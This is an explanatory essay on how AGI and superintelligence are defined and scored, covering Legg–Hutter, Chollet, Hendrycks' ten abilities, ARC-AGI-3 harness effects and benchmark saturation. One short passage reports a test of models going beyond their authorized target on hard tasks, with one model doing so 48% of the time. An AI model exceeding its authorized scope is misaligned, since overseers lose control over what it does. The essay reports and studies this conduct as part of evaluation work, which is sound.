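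Nobody can compute the sum exactly. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires finding a program that describes the environment and showing that no shorter program does. However long one waits, some of the shorter programs will still be running, and they might yet stop and print the right description. Turing showed that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a way to approximate the measure, but the original formula can't be used directly to test a real system.

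The formula still ranks some agents. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. The simple program scores higher because it can use basic patterns in many environments.

The formula doesn't refer to humans, set a threshold or limit how much computing the agent uses. Its weights depend on the abstract computer used to measure program length. Changing the computer alters each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice, but a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, has the highest possible score if it uses the same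 abstract computer as the measure. The weights also have little to do with what people care about. A full description of a hospital would take far more than 20 bits, so the ability to run one hardly affects the score.

François Chollet, who designed the first ARC benchmark, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and the system may still be useless at anything new. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from what it had seen. If two systems start with the same knowledge and have the same experience, the one that ends up with more skill counts as more intelligent.

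On this view, a system could be worse than another at every task today and still be more intelligent. Chollet limits the tasks to a human range and wants to compare systems with people who start from similar knowledge. That is hard to arrange because a language model has read far more than any person, while people inherit the results of a long evolution, and it isn't obvious how much of either should count as experience. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

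### Comparisons with people

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do most economically valuable work better than people can. Morris and colleagues consider economic value a possible measure, but the charter doesn't explain how to apply it. "Most" could refer to most occupations, most hours worked or most of the wages paid. Prices also change. If AI makes some kind of work almost free, that work may soon be a tiny part of the economy, and AI's success at it will then contribute little to meeting the definition. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform.

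Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They add that a system apparently has to be put to work before it can produce economic value, so one that could do most work but was barred by law from doing it might not qualify. The charter doesn't mention physical work, but Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closing of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company didn't have such work in mind.

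Economic tests are older than the charter. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. More recently Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Suleyman's test is easy to score, but Morris and colleagues worry that aiming only at profit could encourage harmful behaviour.

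"Levels of AGI" grades systems separately on performance and on generality, which it defines as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. After comparing nine earlier definitions, the paper sets out six principles. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works inside or whether it is conscious. It should cover both performance and generality. It should include cognitive tasks and the ability to learn new skills, but not require physical tasks. It should depend on a system's potential, not on whether anyone has deployed it. The tests should use tasks that people value in real life, and there should be several stages instead of a single endpoint.

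The result is a grid, which Morris and colleagues filled in with examples as of September 2023:

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
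| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet (superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are those who have the skill being tested. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. The comparison group therefore changes with the task. To reach the second level, Competent AGI, a system has to match the median practitioner of most cognitive skills. No single person can do that, so even this level is superhuman in one sense.

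The grid puts earlier definitions on a common scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who said in 2023 that AGI already existed, were describing Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI, so both could be right about the systems of the time. Autonomy has a separate scale, so using an Expert system purely as a tool does not change its level.

The grid gives generality less attention than performance, classing a system only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), instead divide generality into five degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. The grid also requires good performance on "most" cognitive tasks without listing them, and Morris and colleagues admit that classifying systems clearly will require a standard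 set of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) addresses this with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Aguilera Briones notes that there is also no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, which leaves much of the control with Google DeepMind.

To count as AGI under *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), an AI system must be at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The paper divides this standard into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth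 10% of the score, and a system needs 100% to be AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". They chose equal weights to encourage breadth, so recognising rhythms and speech counts for as much as mathematics. The threshold is surprisingly strict for a definition based on ordinary educated people. An educated adult who has been deaf since birth would lose most of the marks for hearing, and many others would lose a few in calculus or musical judgement. It would be strange to conclude that these people lack general intelligence, so the threshold makes more sense as a checklist for machines than as a description of people.

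### One system under five definitions

Suppose a company builds a system called Marten, and everyone agrees on the following facts:

- Marten has no body. It outperforms the typical employee at 90% of the work that people do at a screen, which accounts for 60% of the country's wages but only 40% of its working hours.
- On a list of 100 cognitive tasks, it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 85 and the 90th percentile on 55.
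- It works unattended for a day at a time.
- It forgets everything at the end of each session, but gets full marks for the nine other abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list.
- It needs 500 attempts to learn an unfamiliar strategy game that a typical adult learns in 10. Each attempt takes Marten one second and the adult one minute.

| Definition | Verdict on Marten | Choice that could change it |
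|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict, only a score that nobody can compute | Adding a threshold and a finite set of environments |
| Chollet, with a typical adult as the standard | Not AGI: it needs 50 times as many attempts | Counting minutes instead of attempts |
| OpenAI's charter, by wages | AGI: it outperforms people at 54% of paid work | Counting hours, which gives 36% |
| Morris and colleagues, with "most" meaning over half | Expert AGI | Taking "most" to mean nine in ten, which makes it Emerging AGI |
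| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI: it scores 90% | Lowering the threshold to 90% |

Some of these verdicts can be disputed even if the numbers stay the same. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. Marten's poor memory hardly matters if this ability counts as one task among a hundred, but Marten may not be a general system if the ability is required. Marten could also write notes to a file and read them in its next session, which might let it pass some tests of long-term memory. However, Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, not ways of compensating for its absence.

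If a person had to approve each of Marten's steps, it would no longer be "highly autonomous" and would fail the charter's definition, but it would keep its place on the DeepMind grid. If it cost ten times as much as an employee, its results under the five definitions might not change, since none of them sets a price, but hardly anyone would use it. Of the definitions in this section, only Majumdar's explicitly accounts for a budget.

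### The values behind the choices

People can agree on everything Marten can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argue that the remaining choices depend on what someone values. The charter's emphasis on paid work is an obvious example. Excluding physical tasks is a less obvious one. Watching a robot make coffee is no harder than marking an essay, so leaving coffee out suggests that mental work matters more. It may also steer money away from robotics.

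Most definitions also treat intelligence as a property of individuals, but a person's achievements depend heavily on colleagues, books and institutions. Bostrom has suggested comparing AI with the combined intellectual capability of humanity, which is a much higher standard than the ability of any one person. If developers tested AI systems in groups with people and other AI systems, they might build different systems and notice different harms.

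Another common assumption is that intelligence means achieving goals, whatever they are. Legg and Hutter's formula takes the rewards as given, so an agent that turned the world into paperclips could get a high score if the environment rewarded paperclips. A person who did this would seem to have missed something important. *Unsocial Intelligence* suggests that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could be part of intelligence. Whether people want machines that question their instructions depends on their values.

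Morris and colleagues offer their levels of AGI as a shared language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. A shared standard can also change what it measures. Universities adapt to rankings, and AI developers may adapt to levels of AGI in the same way.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart accept that definitions involve values and want people to state them openly. This seems right, but it doesn't make every choice equally arbitrary. Once someone has a purpose, facts settle many of the remaining choices. A government that wants to forecast lost wages has a good reason to weight tasks by wages and to count costs, whatever it thinks intelligence is. Some choices also have reasons that aren't about values. For example, a definition that ignores a system's inner workings leaves researchers free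 to test whether human-like results require human-like thinking. *Unsocial Intelligence* acknowledges this argument in a footnote.

### The case for dropping the concept

Some researchers would rather give up on defining AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the concept wrongly assumes human intelligence is general. They say humans only seem general because they don't notice what they can't do. Evolution made people good at walking, seeing and planning, but not at chess. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since it isn't especially hard to write a program that plays far better.

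Goldfeder and colleagues think that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that each well-known definition fails at least one of these tests. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They call the well-educated-adult definition inconsistent because it treats a limited human range as general. In their view, nobody can assess the charter's definition, because doing so would require an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

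They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does well on some must do badly on others. They conclude that specialised systems will beat general ones, as AlphaFold did with proteins. In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, which could adapt to exceed humans at anything humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns.

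Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had already replied to the claim that humans aren't general, accusing its supporters of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They held that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

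That is true, but it is a weak reason to stop using the word "general". People call a hospital general even though it doesn't treat every disease. The no-free-lunch theorem is weak support too, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those with no pattern to learn. Real tasks have a lot in common, so someone who has learned one programming language finds the next one easier. Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments, so the theorem's equal weighting doesn't apply to it. Their formula gives every agent a score, and an agent can get a respectable one without doing well in every environment.

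The definition of SAI leaves many of the same details unspecified as definitions of AGI do. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say what makes a task useful or which humans an SAI must exceed. "Anything humans can do" includes folding laundry, so their goal is broader than most definitions of AGI. They consider their definition closest to Chollet's, but the two can give different results. Marten learns its game in just over eight minutes and the adult takes ten, so Marten is faster, but it needs far more attempts. Their strongest argument is that a fixed list of skills soon goes out of date, whereas the ability to learn doesn't.

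In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, and to the aether, the medium physicists once thought carried light. Neither exists, and better theories replaced them. Vallor holds that a richer account of separate capabilities can likewise do everything "general intelligence" was supposed to do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural".

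The reply from 4gravitons grants much of this but defends AGI as the name of a product. A word processor doesn't rely on any single scientific capacity for processing words, but everyone knows roughly what one is, and it transformed office work without doing everything a secretary did. Similarly, AGI could be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough that employers stop hiring people for them. This makes the concept usable for economic purposes, but we still can't assume that a machine good at those tasks will be good at everything else.

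The phlogiston comparison works best against people who use general intelligence as an explanation. Psychologists have long debated whether the g factor causes people's test results or only summarizes the fact that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that the statistics behind g can't rule out other causes. If g is not a real cause, a theory that relies on it has a serious problem. But someone who calls a system general may only mean that it can do many different things, which can be true without any hidden substance, just as doctors can call people healthy without believing that health is a single thing.

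Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take the opposite view to Vallor's. In a *Nature* commentary described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that general intelligence is a usable concept and that, by reasonable standards, some AI systems already have it. They point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on weaker evidence. This is a fair objection to impossibly strict tests, but we also know that other people have brains like ours, so we can infer more from a few signs of ability in a person than in a machine.

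Vallor's concern is partly practical. In the abstract for a 2026 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, she urges scientists to help remove the idea of general intelligence from research and policy. She wants policymakers to ask which capabilities people and the planet need but don't yet have, instead of when AGI will arrive. That is a good question for someone deciding what to build, but a regulator also has to ask about capabilities that nobody needs, such as designing a weapon, and about what happens when one system combines many capabilities. To ask those questions without the word "AGI", regulators would still need some way to describe how much a single system can do.

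## How definitions become scores

Turning a definition of AGI into a score requires choosing tests, marking the answers and combining the marks. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for their ten-ability definition and gave GPT-4 (2023) a total of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%.

### Ten abilities and one total

Psychologists have written many tests that each try to isolate one mental ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues adapted them for machines. Each ability is worth 10 points.

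| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Work out whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
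| Storing long-term memories | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

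GPT-5 gained 19 of its 30 extra points in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It gained nothing in storing memories, retrieving them or speed.

For these scores, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give sample questions and let graders use the best tests available at the time, rather than setting a fixed exam. This makes cheating harder, because a developer can't train a model on questions that nobody has written yet. But it also means that two graders can give the same system different scores.

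The ten abilities count equally, but the weights within each one are uneven, and some are hard to defend. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Avoiding invented facts, on which both models scored zero, is worth four points, the same as transcribing speech. Most people hiring an assistant would weight these skills differently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and warn that the total can mislead, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

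No official scores exist for the models of 2026. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks newer models on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on this index, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5. However, the index has no mark for human level, so it can show that one model is ahead of another but not how close either is to AGI.

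### What a zero does to an average

Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system can then look general while completely lacking something essential. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

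Here $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of abilities. The exponent $p$ controls how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. With $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. With $p = -1$, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which depends even more on the weakest abilities. As $p$ falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

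For GPT-5, the arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3}{10} = 0.57$$

and the geometric mean is

$$\left(0.9 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3\right)^{1/10} = 0$$

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Marten, the imaginary system with full marks for everything except long-term memory, where it scores zero, would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean of 0%.

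Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with one in a million. The geometric mean of the scores above then comes to 15%. (Fourati reports 16%, having started from a total of 58% instead of 57%.) The result depends heavily on the value chosen. One in a billion would give 8%, and one in a hundred would give 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models' score for storing memories as "near 0%", so the geometric mean depends on the exact score, which nobody has measured.

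To avoid relying on one value of $p$, Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%. The average is less sensitive to the value substituted for zero, but substituting 1% would still raise GPT-5's score to about 36%.

Almost all of the difference between the two kinds of average comes from one ability, the storing of memories. Without it, GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 63% and its geometric mean is 58%. The way Hendrycks and colleagues divide up the mind also matters, because three of their ten abilities concern memory. Merging these three into one, with a score of 27%, would give an arithmetic mean of 65% and raise the geometric mean from 0% to 58%, even though GPT-5 would remember no more than before. Dividing the abilities more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati takes geometric means of the narrower skills within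 each ability, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19% for reasoning and from 60% to about 1% for hearing.

Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests aren't in the same units, and an easier benchmark would have supported a higher number.

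The better argument for Fourati's approach is that some abilities can't make up for a lack of others. An employee who forgets every conversation overnight can't manage a long project, however good they are at calculus. But the same employee could answer unrelated questions very well, so the right value of $p$ depends on the work.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires a score of 100%, so the choice of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI. Every generalized mean of the ten scores is 100% when all of them are 100%, and lower when any falls short. The dispute is only about how far a system is from AGI, although people who quote the number usually want to know that distance.

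### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds its benchmarks on his idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes its third benchmark, a set of 135 small games. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and comes with no instructions. Players have to work out what counts as winning by pressing keys or clicking on cells and watching what changes, then use what they have learned on harder levels. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

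The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Only actions in the game count, so time spent thinking between them doesn't lower the score.

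A total of about 63% could therefore come from an AI that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that matched the baseline on some levels and failed the others.

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept those that at least two people solved completely. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among only the people who finished it. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

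When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model it tested scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher scores for Astra on 55 games that the foundation keeps private. The foundation ran Astra with two different harnesses, which are the software around a model that controls what input it gets, what information it keeps between steps and which tools it can use.

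The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The "provider adapter" instead uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next, and summarizes the history when it gets too long. The foundation also varied how much reasoning Astra did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
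|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter affected Astra's results more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra's worst result with the adapter was far better than its best without it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

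It cost much more than a person, though. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it measures efficiency only by the number of actions taken.

### The model or the whole system

OpenAI had already tested the harness's effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* explained that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history grew long enough, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history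 instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites the gap between Astra's two scores. The headline is only partly right, because GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help and scored 38.3% on games that the foundation considers easier. Most of the difference between that score and Astra's 99.9% therefore probably comes from the model. The effect of a harness also doesn't seem limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents says its general-purpose harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%.

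When the foundation launched the benchmark, it refused to use special harnesses for official scores because people can build their own solutions into them. In its early tests, one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The score on the first game reflected the harness writers' cleverness at least as much as the model's.

The provider adapter is different because it contains no advice about the games. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, since human players remember what they were just thinking. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The foundation now publishes both results.

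The comparison with people becomes less fair when the harness gives the model tools. The foundation also tested Astra in a research harness where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, and the foundation treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

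*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework, recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't reveal how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the system, and a score for the model alone wouldn't predict how the product performs. The paper concedes that a system then counts as more intelligent when someone improves the software around its model, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

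Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for ways around poor long-term memory, such as a very long working memory. They worry that these workarounds hide a weakness and will fail on tasks that last days or weeks. By this standard, Astra's adapter might help it win the games without earning it any points for storing memories. Someone who wants to know what a product can do, or what damage it could cause, should test it with the best harness available. Testing the parts separately is more useful for finding out why it fails.

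It can also be unclear which system deserves credit for a result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the example of the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI can do, but it doesn't measure what Astra can do alone.

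### Astra on other tests

Outside these grid games, Astra's results are uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. AGI Society lists lower scores for practical computer work: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. With tools, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert questions from more than 100 subjects.

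These percentages don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because the tests differ in difficulty. A score of 57% on questions written by specialists in 100 subjects may be more impressive than 98% on an easier test. Comparing Astra with the same group of people on every test would help, but AGI Society notes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, and many of the tests they have proposed have never been tried on Astra.

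An ability score also doesn't measure how a system tends to use its abilities. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats these tendencies as something to measure separately, because two systems with the same abilities could behave very differently.

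### Do human abilities carry over to machines?

Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities come from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in test results. If people who remember numbers well usually remember words well too, but are only slightly better than others at judging rhythms, the method will tend to group the two memory tests under one factor and rhythm under another. In people, a single general factor, the g factor, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores.

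Several studies have applied the same method to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests, and found strong evidence for a similar general factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. An earlier analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), put it at 65.6%.

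Correlated benchmark scores don't show that language models have more general intelligence than people. If we tested children aged five to fifteen on arithmetic and long jump, their scores would be correlated because older children are better at both. Krakauer points out a similar problem with language models, since later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. Companies also train their models on much of the same text and try to do well on the same benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to benchmark scores, calls the analogy with human test-takers mathematical, not cognitive.

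When Krakauer divided the models by release date, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among those from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. By then some companies were training models to reason step by step, which may have made their strengths more distinct. But the last group contained only four models, too few to confirm the change.

These studies can't settle whether machines have the ten human abilities. Krakauer's five main benchmarks cover knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, but not hearing or long-term memory. Adding a memory test wouldn't necessarily help, because factor analysis only works when scores vary, and they wouldn't vary if every model scored zero. The analysis could therefore miss a weakness that all the models share, which is the kind that matters most to Hendrycks and colleagues.

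A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Sorting a list of nonsense words tests working memory in a person who has just heard them, but a language model still has the words in its input and can look at them again. A model's speed depends partly on the chips and the network connection. For this reason, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* leaves speed out of its list of mental abilities, though it recommends measuring it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed and give it a tenth of the total score.

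Google DeepMind's list also has ten abilities and draws on research about people, but it is quite different. It consists of perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. It has no separate entries for mathematics or general knowledge. Research on human intelligence evidently supports more than one list. That does little harm if we use either list as a checklist, because it is obvious without factor analysis that a system with no long-term memory is missing something useful. It is a bigger problem for a total score, which depends on having ten abilities and counting each one equally.

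The DeepMind framework proposes a profile of abilities instead of a single total. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the profile would show what percentage of people each system outperforms on each ability. An independent group would check the tasks and results, and the tasks would stay private.

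*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a plan that has not yet been carried out, and its profiles are hypothetical. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce, so Google launched a public competition alongside the paper to create some.

### How a benchmark wears out

A new benchmark is most informative when models do badly on it. Once it is well known, companies want a high score. They can get one by making the model better at the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure or just at that particular benchmark, and the published score doesn't show which they did.

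The ARC Prize Foundation believes both things happened with its first two benchmarks, which used puzzles about coloured grids. It kept the test puzzles secret, but they resembled the public ones. A company could therefore have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a secret puzzle would no longer be very new to the model. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly used the benchmark's code numbers for colours in its reasoning, although the foundation had not given it the code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much they improved its score.

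For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The best score still rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, whereas the first ARC benchmark stayed difficult for about five years. Because the private games were different, simple memorization is unlikely to explain Astra's result. Practice on other unfamiliar games could still have helped, but that would be harder to classify, because someone who gets better at new games by playing many different ones has learned something general.

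Other benchmarks have followed a similar path. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.3% at its launch to 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered just over a quarter of the FrontierMath questions. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its questions while developing o3. Even when nobody has cheated, researchers can no longer use a benchmark to distinguish the leading models once they all score above 90%.

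Researchers then replace the test with a harder one, which can look like moving the goalposts. The foundation does this openly. It describes its series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI, so each version has to concentrate on whatever AI still does badly. A low score on a new version is therefore poor evidence that AI is weak in general. High scores are also limited evidence of general intelligence. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that there was nothing general about the original ARC puzzles, which he called "so specific and weird".

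The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Until now it has used puzzles that untrained members of the public could solve. The new tests could measure something valuable, but they would no longer compare AI with ordinary people, most of whom have never invented anything important or improved an AI system.

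## How superintelligence is defined and used

A system must match people to count as AGI, and far surpass them at nearly everything to count as superintelligence. Writers disagree about which people to compare it with, how far it must surpass them, and which tasks count. These disagreements mattered less when superintelligence was mostly a subject for philosophers and novelists. Now a company also has the word in its name, several others have made superintelligence their stated goal, and tens of thousands of people want governments to prohibit it.

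### From Good's machine to Bostrom's definition

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

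The argument doesn't depend on the word "all". A machine that designed excellent computers but couldn't write a sonnet could still start an intelligence explosion. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also argues, about a later version of the argument, that only domains that help to increase intelligence matter for an explosion.

The words "any man" cause the opposite problem by making the definition too weak for the argument. No single person designed GPT-6 Astra or the chips it runs on. A machine could far surpass every individual engineer and still be worse at building AI than a company of several thousand people. Running many copies of the machine might close the gap, depending on how well the copies worked together. The definition doesn't cover that.

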